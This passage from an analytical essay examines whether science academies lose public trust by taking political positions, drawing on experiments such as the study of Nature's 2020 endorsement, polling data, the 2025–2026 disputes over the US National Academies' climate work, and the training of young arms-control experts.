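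In the second experiment, 636 people compared a scientist who took part in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. Participants again rated the activist as less competent and more hypocritical, and this time they also trusted the activist's whole field less. Reading about both scientists may have drawn attention to the difference between them, so the effect might be smaller for someone who reads about only the activist in a newspaper. But a real activist may be in the news many times, which could strengthen the effect.

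Individual scientists also risk losing credibility when they engage in party politics. Pielke cites research on 98,000 academics on Twitter, which found that non-partisan scientists had the most credibility and that those who posted stronger political views had less. In experiments with invented profiles, scientists on both the left and the right were seen as less credible. Nearly half of the scientists studied posted political content.

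### When a journal backs a candidate

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect the following summer on 4,260 Americans. Half read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. The rest read about the journal's new visual design. Both groups answered questions about *Nature* and American scientists in general.

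| Change after reading of the endorsement, in standard deviations | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* gives well-informed advice | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| US scientists give well-informed advice | −0.13 | +0.05 (could be chance) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (could be chance) |

The journal's losses are very large. If answers followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.85 standard deviations would move someone from average trust to below about 80% of the others. The loss of trust in scientists in general was 15% to 25% as large as the loss for *Nature*. If the two camps were equal in size, average trust in scientists' impartiality would fall by only about 0.07, but most of those scientists had almost no connection to *Nature*.

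Zhang also offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for the *Nature* article, compared with about 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. This matters more than their opinion of the journal, because the Delta variant was spreading at the time and the information they turned down might have protected them.

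Zhang found almost no evidence that *Nature*'s endorsement changed what people thought of either candidate, even on the pandemic and the use of science, which the journal had stressed.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure *Nature* had made one. This suggests the first group was learning something new about the journal, not just reacting to a reminder of politics. An institution seen as neutral may therefore lose the most trust the first time it takes a side.

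Zhang points out that the experiment shows only the effect such an endorsement can have, without measuring this one's actual effect on the public. Most Americans never read *Nature*'s editorials, although conservative media reported widely on the endorsements by scientific journals. Participants also answered right away, and Zhang did not survey them again to see whether their distrust lasted.

Newer experiments make it unlikely that the result was a fluke. *Presidential Candidate Endorsements by Scientific Journal Decrease Trust in Science* (Syropoulos et al., 2026) reports three experiments, with 6,281 participants in total, on journals that had endorsed Democrats or opposed Trump in 2020 or 2024. According to Pielke, participants read either a neutral description of a journal or the same description with excerpts from its editorial. Those who saw the excerpts had less trust in science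 as an institution and were more likely to think that scientists' values shape their findings. Moderates as well as conservatives lost trust, while liberals' trust hardly changed.

The loss of trust among moderates shows that committed opponents are not the only people who mind. It also shows how easily people generalise, because each participant read about only one journal before answering questions about science as a whole.

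None of these experiments concerned an academy. The closest case is an experiment on a professional body called the Economics Professors of America. When researchers made the body seem more political, participants trusted both it and economists in general less. An academy that seemed political might damage trust more, since it claims to represent the best scientists in every field.

### A policy is not a candidate

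One might conclude from Kotcher's and Zhang's results that scientists can safely recommend policies but should never recommend politicians. Zhang thinks the two results are compatible and explains them with a scale that Donner proposed. Statements with few value judgements are at one end. Further along, a scientist supports particular policies, and near the far end, the scientist urges people to use particular tactics to get those policies adopted, such as voting for someone. According to Donner, the risk to the scientist's credibility increases along the scale.

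This makes sense, because endorsing a candidate tells people much more about an academy's views than recommending a policy does. A voter who hears that an academy supports the test ban learns its opinion of one treaty, but a voter who hears that it has endorsed a presidential candidate may assume that it also agrees with the candidate about taxes and immigration. People who support one candidate also oppose the other, whereas a treaty can have supporters in both parties.

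But the experiments also differed in the speaker and the political climate. Kotcher's speaker was an unknown individual in 2014, and Zhang's was a famous institution during a pandemic, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the difference between recommending a policy and recommending a candidate. To find out, researchers would have to test both kinds of statement from the same institution. Zhang also wanted someone to test whether *Nature* would have lost as much trust by criticising the Trump administration without endorsing anyone.

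For academies, the important cases lie in between. A recommendation against a missile shield is formally about policy, but if the shield is one of the president's favourite programmes, many voters will hear it as an attack on the president. A call to keep weapons plutonium away from thieves is also advocacy, but hardly anyone would object to it.

Pielke instead distinguishes between individuals and institutions. He defends scientists who speak politically as citizens, and says he does so all the time. But he thinks a national academy should not use its authority to side with one part of the public against another, because it is supposed to serve everyone. The experiments on endorsements fit this view fairly well. The SDI petition is a harder case for his view, because the members who signed it were using the freedom he defends, yet by Press's account the academy still lost its chance to advise.

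Scientists who speak on policy may lose trust that they still deserve. In *Science Shouldn't Be Political*, Hyde accepts that politicised science can still be objective, but argues that the loss of trust is a good reason to stay out of politics except in rare cases. If an academy publishes a sound estimate of how small a nuclear test can be and then recommends a treaty, the recommendation does not make the estimate any less sound. Readers who stop believing the estimate are mistaken, but the academy could have foreseen their reaction.

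An academy might still decide that a danger is serious enough to justify losing some trust. That argument is hard to make for election endorsements, which seem to persuade almost nobody. The argument is stronger for recommendations to governments, because a minister may act on advice that never changes public opinion.

### What people say they want

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked people several times which of two statements comes closer to their view, "even if neither is exactly right". One is that scientists should "take an active role in public policy debates about scientific issues". The other is that they should "focus on establishing sound scientific facts and stay out of public policy ...". Pew Research Center (2024) last reported on the question after putting it to 4,798 adults in an October 2024 survey, in which 51% favoured an active role and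 48% favoured staying out.

Tyson and Kennedy (2024), in *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking*, report that Democrats preferred an active role for scientists in policy debates by 67% to 32%, while Republicans wanted them to stay out by 64% to 35%, counting people who lean towards each party. Overall support for an active role fell from 60% in 2019 and early 2020 to 48% in 2022. Between those surveys, many Americans had watched scientists take part in a policy debate, and some evidently disapproved.

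Opinions about scientists' judgement were just as mixed. Only 43% thought that scientific experts usually make better policy decisions on scientific issues than other people, and half thought that scientists judge solely by the facts. Yet *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) found that in October 2025, 77% of Americans were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public interest, including 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans. Many people therefore trust scientists but would rather not have them in policy debates.

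People elsewhere appear more open to scientists' involvement in policy. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* records that participants rated their agreement with statements such as "Scientists should be more involved in the policy-making process". 21% disagreed that scientists should be more involved in policymaking, and 23% disagreed that they should actively advocate specific policies. About a quarter chose the middle of the scale, so roughly half were in favour. Many more, 83%, wanted scientists to communicate with the public about science.

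The results differ from Pew's partly because the questions differ. Pew makes people choose between two options, and the one for staying out of policy debates also mentions establishing sound facts, which many people find appealing. Neither option fits someone who wants scientists to establish the facts first and then join the debate. In the international survey, the same person could simply agree that scientists should advocate policies, or choose the middle answer. Both surveys are useful, but an academy could make almost any policy on public statements look popular by quoting only one of them.

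People can want governments to use science without wanting scientists to get involved in politics. In a May 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans, Verasight's *A majority say policy decisions should be guided by scientific research* (2026), 62% agreed that people should use research findings when making policy and 10% disagreed. In Germany, the share who thought political decisions should rest on science rose from 56% in September 2019, when the question was about climate protests, to 81% in April 2020, when it was about the coronavirus. Over the same period, *An anchor in troubled times* reports, the share who thought it was not up to scientists to get involved in politics also rose. Germans may have wanted politicians to listen to scientists and then make the decisions themselves, which is close to what Gluckman and most academies recommend.

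Surveys like these can also disagree with experiments, because people answer a general question by thinking of scientists in general, but react to a particular scientist by thinking about what that scientist has just said. A Republican who tells Pew that scientists should stay out of politics may be pleased when a physicist argues for missile defence, and a Democrat who wants scientists in every debate may still lose faith in one who calls for more nuclear power plants.

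Averages can hide such reactions. Researchers surveyed Americans just before and after the March for Science, a series of rallies in April 2017, and found that liberals' opinion of scientists improved while conservatives' got worse, as Thürmer and colleagues report. If two groups of equal size shift equally in opposite directions, the average does not change. An academy that has to advise governments of both parties should care about the gap between liberals and conservatives as well as the average.

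### From climate to weapons

Most research on scientists' credibility concerns climate change, health or elections, and none of the experiments described so far involved nuclear weapons or defence. Dr Wilson discussed nuclear power plants, but only as a source of energy. Applying these results to an academy's statement on a test ban is therefore a guess.

The international survey contains one question about defence. Cologna and her colleagues asked people how much priority scientists should give to four goals, on a scale from 1 to 5. Improving public health scored 4.49, solving energy problems 4.38 and reducing poverty 4.09. Developing defence and military technology scored lowest, at 3.10. People generally thought scientists gave this work more attention than it deserved, and those who thought so most strongly had less trust in scientists.

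People may distrust scientists because of weapons research, or they may suspect scientists of working on weapons because they already distrust them. The survey can't distinguish between the two. The survey question was also about building military technology, whereas academies mostly advise on limiting it. If the public dislikes weapons research, an academy might gain some trust by working on disarmament, or it might lose some because people associate it with the military. Country averages also ranged from 1.88 in Uruguay to 4.07 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, so the same joint statement could raise trust in one academy that signs it and lower trust in another.

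There is reason to expect scientists to lose less trust over security policy than over climate change, at least for technical reports. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, a 2025 study of 7,800 Americans, found that liberals trusted all 35 scientific professions more than conservatives did, but that the gap was wide for climate scientists and narrower for technical and applied professions such as industrial chemistry, according to CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*. Seismologists who estimate the size of an explosion may well start with more trust from conservatives than climate scientists do, though they could lose it by telling the Senate how to vote.

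Academies that speak on security policy may also have to contradict the military, which Americans trust about as much as scientists. Pew found in 2024 that 78% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military and 76% in scientists, compared with 33% for elected officials. A physicist who contradicts a general therefore lacks the large advantage in public trust that a climate scientist has over a politician, and the general can usually claim to have seen secret evidence.

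Secrecy and funding could reduce trust further. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports that 84% of Americans were at least somewhat confident that scientists provide trustworthy information about their own area. But 70% thought scientists would not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study. If a defence ministry pays for a report and keeps part of it classified, many readers will probably assume that the scientists are hiding findings the ministry dislikes, even if the committee recommends nothing.

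None of this research measures how much ministers and generals trust scientists, though their trust often matters more to an academy than the public's. Press was worried about politicians rather than voters. An official who dislikes an academy's recommendation may ignore its calculations too, or may still rely on them because nobody else has done them.

### How an academy could find out

An academy could test most of this with an experiment much like Zhang's. Participants would read a short account of the academy's work on a nuclear test ban. The account would have six versions, four of them with the same technical findings.

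| What participants read | What it would help to test |
|---|---|
| News about the academy's building | Nothing by itself, but the other groups need a comparison |
| Technical findings only | Whether any work on weapons affects trust |
| Findings and a list of options | Whether options cost more trust than findings |
| Findings and a call to ratify the treaty | The effect of advocacy |
| Findings and a call to reject the treaty | Whether people dislike advocacy or only advice they disagree with |
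| News that the academy declined to comment | The effect of silence |

The experiment needs the text that calls for rejecting the treaty. If conservatives lost trust only when the academy favoured the treaty, and liberals only when it opposed the treaty, the academy would know that people objected to its particular position. If both groups lost trust in both cases, they would be objecting to the academy taking any position at all. The academy would have to tell participants afterwards which texts were invented, since it could hardly publish both recommendations.

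Everyone would then separately rate the physicist who led the work, the academy, and scientists in general. They should also say whether they believe a specific finding, such as that nobody can confidently hide a test larger than one or two kilotons. If people like the academy less but still believe its figures, advocacy has done little harm to its main job. Offering them the full report, as Zhang offered vaccine articles, would show whether they still want to hear from the academy.

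To detect a loss of 0.15 standard deviations, the size that Thürmer and his colleagues found for conventional activism in their first experiment, each version would need about 700 readers (16 divided by 0.15²). Testing Democrats and Republicans separately doubles that, so six versions would need about 8,400 people. At the roughly $2 that the same researchers paid each participant in their second experiment, this would cost about $17,000 before the survey company's fees, a small sum for an institution whose reputation is at stake. Asking the same people again a month later would cost more but would show whether any loss lasts, a question that Zhang had to leave open.

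Outside researchers should run the experiment, because the academy would have an interest in the answer. They could publish their plan in advance and report the results whatever they were. They could also repeat the experiment in other countries that have nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's, since American party politics may explain much of what researchers have found so far.

Officials and their staff would be much harder to recruit, and no survey company could supply thousands of them. But an effect as large as the one on *Nature*'s reputation among Trump supporters could be detected reliably with about 22 people in each group. A study of a few dozen congressional aides could therefore probably show whether a recommendation would cause a ruinous loss of trust in an academy, though it could not detect a small loss.

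## Does hostility to science grow when academies speak or when they keep silent?

Experiments on credibility measure what people think a few minutes after reading something. The speaker who warned the Rome conference in 1989 about an anti-scientific movement was worried about a slower change, in which people turn against science because academies neglect urgent problems. Critics of outspoken academies instead expect political advice to make enemies of people who would otherwise have left science alone.

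An academy's choice to speak or keep silent can affect only people who hear about its statements or expect it to make them. Most citizens probably could not name their national academy's last report, so the choice may have little effect on public opinion, and the hostility that academies meet may have other causes.

### The movement of the 1980s

Gottstein did not record what the speaker meant by the movement, and there was no single one. In the United States, creationists wanted schools to teach the biblical account of creation alongside evolution. In western Europe, the Greens and others campaigned against genetic engineering and nuclear power, especially after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Astrology and alternative medicine were popular on both continents. Some people in the peace movement blamed physicists for the arms race, and that accusation may have worried an audience of weapons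 experts most.

Gerald Holton, a physicist and historian of science at Harvard, complained in *Science and Anti-Science* (1993) that the label "anti-science" lumps together very different things whose main similarity is that they annoy people who consider themselves enlightened. He thought the serious kind was a rival picture of the world rather than simple ignorance of science, so teaching people more facts would not change their minds. Holton feared it most when a political movement took it up, as the Nazis did with "Aryan" physics.

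If Holton is right, academies can do little about the most committed opponents of science, whether they speak or not. But someone who opposes a reactor near their home may trust physics and distrust only the company that runs it. An academy could help such a person by examining the reactor's safety. If it refuses, it may confirm their suspicion that scientists side with industry. The warning in Rome makes more sense for people like this.

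Creationism offers a rough check on both predictions. The US National Academy of Sciences published a booklet against teaching creationism as science in 1984, and it supported the legal challenge to a Louisiana law on teaching it, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1987. Gallup found that 44% of Americans in 1982 and 46% in 2012 believed that God had created humans in their present form within the last 10,000 years or so. In thirty years of speaking plainly, the academy did not persuade many believers or visibly add to their number, although people can hold this belief and still trust scientists on other subjects.

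### Whose trust fell, and when

The General Social Survey, a long-running poll of American adults, measures their confidence in the people running the scientific community. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat analysed the answers from 1974 to 2010 in *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere* (2012). Conservatives began the period with more trust in science than liberals or moderates and ended it with the least, while the differences between most other groups stayed about the same. Confidence did not rise as more people went to college, as it should have if education produced trust, nor did it fall in every group, as it should have if modern life made everyone disillusioned.

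The share of conservatives with a great deal of confidence in science fell from nearly half to about a third. The decline was steepest among the better educated, so poor schooling cannot explain it. Gauchat attributes it partly to a change in science's public role. People once associated science with defence and the space race, but later with environmental and health regulation, which conservatives tend to oppose.

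American polls of the time barely showed the danger that the speaker in Rome described, since there was no general collapse of trust. A decline over 36 years is also very hard to attribute to anything an academy said or failed to say.

The next large fall was much faster. In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists dropped from about 85% in April 2020 to 61% in the autumn of 2023, while Democrats' confidence stayed close to 90%. Scientists were advising governments almost daily for much of this time, so their involvement is a more likely cause of the fall than silence. But people also faced school closures and vaccine requirements, and many may have blamed scientists for those policies rather than for speaking.

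This American pattern does not hold everywhere. Cologna and her colleagues found that right-wing people trusted scientists less in some of the 68 countries they surveyed, but that in others political views made no difference or left-wing people trusted them less. An academy outside the United States should not assume that its critics will come from the right.

### A study nobody had asked for

Critics have recently accused the US National Academies both of speaking too much and of speaking too little. The complaint that they speak too much began with climate change. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which gave it the legal basis for regulating them. On 29 July 2025 it proposed to withdraw this finding. Nine days later the National Academies announced a "fast-track" review of the evidence, to be published before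 the agency decided.

No department had requested the review, and the academies paid for it themselves. Ars Technica's *National Academies to fast-track a new climate assessment* (2025) called this a departure from their usual practice of answering government requests. The committee, chaired by Shirley Tilghman, a molecular biologist and former president of Princeton University, reported in September that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that the evidence for it was now stronger.

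James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, had already begun an inquiry. He called the decision to review the EPA's proposal "a blatant partisan act", according to the American Institute of Physics. A year later Comer (2026) set out his case in a letter to the academy's new president, Neil Shubin, drawing on nearly 1,500 pages the academy had handed over.

His best evidence is an email that Marcia McNutt, then the academy's president, sent on 31 July 2025 to a donor whose family endowment she hoped to use for the review. She wrote that the EPA was relying on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers" and that withdrawing the finding would end federal investment in reducing carbon dioxide. She may have been right about the report. But she wrote this a week before announcing a supposedly open-minded review, and she discussed policy consequences when she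 should have been asking only whether the evidence had changed.

The documents also show that the academies kept the climate scientist Inez Fung off the committee because her earlier work raised concerns about bias, but then made her one of the peer reviewers. This is odd but defensible, since reviewers do not write the conclusions. However, the academies have refused to release their internal discussion of conflicts of interest.

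Another of Comer's charges is much weaker. He wrote that the academies had decided the result in advance, because their announcement of the review described the harm from greenhouse gases as "beyond scientific dispute". But his footnote cites a press release of 17 September, which accompanied the finished report, so the phrase is evidence of what the committee concluded rather than what the academies had assumed in August.

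Defenders of the report can point out that its authors and reviewers included former Trump administration officials and researchers with ties to the fossil fuel industry, according to E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*. Tilghman said the committee also considered more than 200 public comments. These are good reasons to trust the report, even if the president who commissioned it had already made up her mind.

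### The chapter for judges

The academies' other climate dispute did them more damage. The National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, publish a manual that helps judges understand scientific evidence. It first appeared in 1994, after the Supreme Court told judges to screen out unreliable science (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The fourth edition, published on 31 December 2025, added a chapter on climate science.

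Part of this chapter dealt with attribution, which means estimating how much climate change has contributed to a particular event. Researchers compare the chance of a heat wave, for example, in today's climate with its chance in a simulated climate without human emissions. If the chance rises from 1% a year without the emissions to 5% with them, the event is five times as likely, and four-fifths of the present risk is due to the emissions. Linking that risk to one company's products takes further steps that are harder to defend.

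Those steps matter in court because nearly two dozen lawsuits seek damages from fossil fuel companies, which could cost them billions of dollars. Republican attorneys general from 27 states asked the Judicial Center on 29 January 2026 to withdraw the chapter. It did so on 6 February, but the academies left the chapter on their website.

Twenty-one attorneys general then wrote to the academy on the letterhead of the Montana Department of Justice (2026). They complained that both authors, Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University, had publicly called for rapid cuts in emissions. The authors had also thanked Michael Burger, a lawyer who represents Honolulu in its suit against energy companies, for his comments. The attorneys general reminded the academy that it received more than $200 million from the federal government. They also objected to its workshops on diversity and a report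 on misinformation, so the chapter was evidently not their only complaint.

McNutt refused to disavow the chapter. Wentz and Horton replied that scientists, judges and staff at both institutions had reviewed it, and that it had met "the same rigorous standards as every other chapter", as Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges' manual* (2026) reports. Democratic attorneys general and members of Congress wanted the Judicial Center to restore it, arguing that partisan officials should have no say in what counts as reliable science.

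The critics' case grew stronger as they learned more about Burger's part in the chapter. In April the House Judiciary Committee (2026) cited an analysis that found about 47.8% textual similarity between the chapter and a 2020 article by Burger, Wentz and Horton. The similarity proved little about who had written the chapter, because Wentz and Horton could have been reusing their own work. But at the end of September the committee's staff published emails that answered the question more directly. Pielke (2026) describes them in *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies*.

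In December 2022 an adviser to the academies invited Burger to write the chapter and suggested basing it on the article. Burger disclosed his work for plaintiffs, and the committee of judges and scientists overseeing the manual decided in March 2023 that he should not be an author. It also warned Wentz and Horton that bias towards a legal position "might inadvertently surface" in the discussion of attribution. Burger agreed to step aside but kept helping to draft and edit the chapter "behind the scenes", as he put it.

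Pielke, who has campaigned against the chapter since March, calls this stealth advocacy. He has a good case, because judges who used the manual needed to know that a lawyer for one side had worked on the text, and the authors did not tell them. The committee had noticed the conflict of interest and chosen a reasonable remedy, but it did not work. An interested author may still write an accurate chapter, and Pielke himself notes that a footnote acknowledged the 2020 article.

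### Threats, withdrawal and review

The pressure on the academies had by then shifted from the chapter to their funding. In May, House Republicans asked the administration to investigate whether it should bar the academies from all federal funding. In mid-July the academies published a separate report on attribution. In *National Academies finds growing evidence linking climate change to disasters*, Harvey and Hiar (2026) expected that report to receive unusually close scrutiny. On 19 July President Trump wrote that the academy was "run by Radical Left" Democrats and had published fraudulent manuals. He ordered the officials who can exclude organisations from federal contracts and grants to investigate the academy, the Missoula Current reported.

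Less than three weeks later the academy took the chapter off its website. The National Academies' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announced an independent review of how the chapter was produced and said that the validity of climate science was not in question. The process was the right thing to review, but the timing was poor. The academy had resisted for six months and gave way only after the president threatened its funding. McNutt's departure on 30 June may also have made it easier to change course, but outsiders had little reason to see the review as voluntary.

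More than twenty attorneys general wrote to Congress and federal agencies in August, calling the review an apparent "sham", as Rosentreter (2026) reports in *22 state AGs question National Academies' taxpayer funding*. They wanted the agencies to stop funding the academies, but some of their demands were sensible, including an outside panel and publication of the procedure and findings. An academy that wants to restore trust should accept these demands, whoever makes them.

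On 28 August Comer gave the academy two weeks to hand over the documents it was withholding and said he might compel it to if it did not. A spokesperson had said that the review should finish by the fall (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). The National Academy of Sciences did not announce the start of the review until 15 October, after the Judiciary Committee's staff had published the emails.

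The politics may change before the academy has answered its critics. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so Comer and the other Republican chairs will lose their committees in January 2027. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, has put climate science on the committee's agenda for that month, according to *A New Top Priority for House Democrats* (Curwood and Doering, 2026). The questions about Burger will be just as serious under a Democratic chair, but the academy may no longer have to answer them in public.

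### Protests against silence

A few months before the fast-track review, members of the same academy criticized it for saying too little. The Trump administration had dismissed thousands of government scientists and frozen research money. In February 2025 McNutt told members by email that she was working behind the scenes to influence the administration. Three members, the economist Charles Manski, the astrophysicist Ray Weymann and the climate scientist Ben Santer, thought this inadequate. In *Strong Scientific Leaders Must Speak Out against the Trump Administration's Science Denial*, published in Scientific American, they called on the academy, as an institution, to denounce the dismissals and cuts.

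Members had previously protested in their own names. In 2018, 1,220 of them, about 45% of those living in the United States, asked the government in a signed letter to stop censoring its scientists and stay in the Paris climate agreement. Manski and his colleagues argued that the situation was now too serious for individual signatures. They also said citizens needed accurate information to make decisions, which is close to the warning in Rome. But they offered no evidence that the academy's restraint had made anyone more hostile to science.

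The 2018 figure can support either side. A letter with so many signatures has some claim to represent the academy, but 55% of the American members did not sign. Some presumably disagreed, and others may not have replied to the email. A council statement would have been on behalf of all members.

McNutt's quiet approach did not protect the academy from the president, and his opponents were still dissatisfied when she spoke publicly. In June 2026 she criticised a plan to give political appointees the final say on research grants, but also urged scientists to work more closely with industry. The head of the campaign group Stand Up for Science accused her of "the selling out of science to the Tech Bros" (Mogensen, 2026, *U.S. science must innovate or die, National Academy of Sciences president says*).

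The Royal Society faced a similar protest over Elon Musk, whom it had elected a Fellow in 2018 for his work on rockets and electric cars. In August 2024 more than 70 Fellows complained that his posts on X during riots in England were likely to inflame the violence. Lawyers advised the Society that Musk had not broken its code of conduct, and it took no action. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop resigned her fellowship in November.

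The complaint grew more serious in early 2025, when Musk was helping the Trump administration cut spending, including research funding. More than 3,000 scientists signed an open letter by the biologist Stephen Curry criticising the Society's silence. Fellows met in March and agreed that the Society should defend science against growing threats, but its statement afterwards did not name Musk. Its president, Sir Adrian Smith, then told Fellows that judging each other's political views and actions could do more harm than good.

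Smith's argument is strong where a Fellow has only expressed an opinion. If the Society expelled one member for his politics, campaigners would demand a ruling on the next, and members would soon be quarrelling about elections. But many critics objected to what Musk was doing to research, not to his opinions. The Society could have condemned the American cuts by name and left his fellowship alone. This would have answered much of the complaint without requiring the Society to judge its members' politics.

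### Whose hostility?

In these cases, most of those who protested against silence were scientists. An academy can lose members and cooperation because of their anger, but that anger is nearly the opposite of an anti-scientific movement. The National Academies' critics, who attacked them for speaking, were mostly elected officials, and it is far from clear that they spoke for the public.

| Possible source of hostility | What one would expect | What happened in the US dispute |
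|---|---|---|
| The wider public | Trust falls after the academies act | Republicans' confidence in scientists was 66% in October 2024 and 65% a year later, just after the fast-track review |
| Partisan conflict | Attackers and defenders divide by party | Republican officials attacked the academies, and Democratic officials defended them |
| Organised interests | People with money or lawsuits at stake get involved | Allies of oil companies investigated one panel, and a plaintiffs' lawyer helped to draft the chapter |

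Pew's figures do not rule out a public reaction, because they concern scientists in general and Pew collected them before the manual appeared. But the 2025 review was widely reported and contradicted a Republican president on a subject that divides the parties, so a strong backlash might have shown up in them.

There is more evidence of organised interests. Hiar, Clark and Harvey (2026), in *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report*, found that an opposition research firm, Argus Insight, had sent at least nine records requests to universities that employed members of the attribution panel, seeking the members' internal messages. Two people left the 15-person panel amid the scrutiny. The reporters cite an estimate that climate lawsuits could, at worst, cost fossil fuel companies more than $100 billion, which is enough to motivate attacks on a report before its contents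 are known.

The industry's opponents also tried to use the academies. Burger's law firm represents most of the cities and counties suing the industry, and a favourable chapter in a judges' manual could have been worth a good deal to them. The dispute probably became so bitter because both sides expected what the academies said to affect verdicts.

This hostility is also not clearly a response to either speech or silence. The chapter and the attribution report were technical advice, like the American Physical Society's study of missile defence, and did not call for a policy, but they were about to become evidence in court. An academy that avoided all political statements would still have met most of this hostility.

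### Telling the predictions apart

A better test would follow the same people over several years. If speaking increases hostility, trust should fall among people who heard the academy and hold steady among those who did not. If silence increases it, trust should fall among people who worried about a danger, expected the academy to address it and noticed that it had not.

Ordinary polls would probably miss either effect. Suppose a statement on missile defence lowers trust in an academy by 0.85 standard deviations among those who hear of it, the same drop *Nature* suffered among Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment. If one adult in twenty hears of it, the national average falls by about 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting a change that small would take nearly 9,000 people in each of two separate surveys. Far fewer would be needed if researchers surveyed the same people repeatedly and asked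 what they had heard, but they would have to start before the statement, since people who follow such news differ from those who do not.

Comparing countries could help show whether silence increases hostility. Seven academies signed the G7 statement on nuclear weapons in 2024, and many others said nothing. If trust later fell more in countries whose academies said nothing, especially among people worried about nuclear war, that would support the warning from Rome about silence. But countries differ in many other ways, so one such comparison would be weak evidence.

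Both predictions may also be right, but about different people. Most Democrats want scientists in policy debates and most Republicans do not, so an academy could lose some trust whether it spoke or kept silent. The useful question would then be which loss does more harm to its work.

### When the client is also the subject

The companies with most to lose in the climate dispute were not the academies' clients. On weapons, however, the department that pays for a study may also own the programme under examination. If it dislikes the answer, it can commission fewer studies or keep the next one secret, without starting a public quarrel. The harm from speaking would then be that some reports are never written, which polls of public trust cannot detect.

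Reliance on government money makes this worse. The House Science Committee (2026) put the government's share of the National Academies' funding at around 85%. An academy can pay for a study itself, as the US academies did in 2025, but it then lacks the protection of an outside request. When General Shalikashvili requested the test-ban study in 2000, opponents of the treaty could not easily accuse the academy of inventing a reason to interfere. A request from Congress, preferably from members of both parties, might provide similar protection for a study of a president's missile shield.

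Gauchat's explanation gives some hope, because conservatives trusted science more when they connected it with defence. But advice on arms control may not gain the same trust, because it helps to regulate the armed forces.

Conflicts of interest are also harder to avoid in this field. Few people who have not worked for a weapons laboratory understand warheads, so an academy cannot exclude everyone with a stake in the answer. The committee on the test ban openly included former weapons designers, so readers could take their careers into account. The judges' manual went wrong because Burger's role was hidden. If an academy removes a contractor's adviser from a missile defence panel, it should make sure the adviser is not still editing the draft.

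The House inquiries could also affect private dialogue. Comer claims that Congress is entitled to see "any and all internal NAS documents" because it created the academy. The Science Committee's leaders complained that only four of the attribution panel's 36 meetings were open to the public, and suggested standards like those for government advisory committees, which include open sessions and accessible records. More openness would have helped with the climate chapter. But if Comer's claim extended to CISAC, its members could no longer promise Russian or Chinese colleagues that their remarks would stay private, and some of those colleagues might face serious consequences if their remarks were disclosed.

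## Does security work attract young scientists or repel them?

Private talks and technical studies both rely on a few people who understand weapons, and their successors need years of training. A physicist who can model an earthquake still has to learn how warheads work and what a treaty allows, and may have to wait for a security clearance. Academies are badly placed to start this training early, because they usually elect members in middle age or later, for research they have already done.

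Edoardo Amaldi was 80 when he hosted the 1989 conference in Rome. Rudolf Peierls of the Royal Society had turned 82 the day before it opened. One speaker there wanted academies to keep to limited questions and to attract younger scientists with special abilities. He presumably thought a hard, well-defined problem would appeal to a good young researcher. But some people might join to warn the public, and others might go wherever there is a steady job.

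### Training for senior scientists

CISAC wanted to train people as well as advise governments. Gottstein records that in 1988 Panofsky listed creating a "cadre of independent experts" among its three goals. But its 1984 course on arms control was for academy members, most of whom had long careers behind them. Seminars on missile defence and crisis management followed at the academy's next two annual meetings. Retraining senior scientists may be the quickest way to get more experts, since they already know the science, but they have fewer years left to use what they learn.

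The committee was unsuitable for beginners. Its members in 1985 included the presidents of Caltech, Rockefeller University and the Carnegie Corporation. Leaders at that level can get meetings with ministers that a postdoctoral researcher usually cannot.

At the 1990 conference, participants said academies could provide personal contacts for younger people, and Giorgio Salvini wanted academies to support exchanges. In Hamburg in 2008, the organisers made young scientists the rapporteurs. Rapporteurs had been influential at the early conferences, where they summarised the papers and each author got only about five minutes to comment. In Hamburg they spoke at the end, after the authors had presented their own work. Gottstein reports that the idea won much applause, but he later wrote that a larger role for the conferences would require "a rejuvenation of the circle of participants". Catherine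 Kelleher, who gave the first lecture at the 2010 conference, had lectured on a related topic at the first conference 22 years earlier.

Young academies, which elect researchers early in their careers, might get around the problem. The Global Young Academy's *Science advice in challenging settings* includes a joint session with INGSA's European branch in its programme, although the first three panels are about artificial intelligence.

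### A school for beginners

Amaldi had already helped to start the International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts (ISODARCO), which was better suited to students. According to *Fighting nuclear proliferation through education* (Foradori and Giacomello, 2018), the school grew out of his conversation in the early 1960s with Carlo Schaerf, a junior physicist working in Panofsky's laboratory at Stanford. Its first course, near Rome in June 1966, had nine lecturers and 23 participants. A typical winter course has since drawn about 80, mostly postgraduate and doctoral students.

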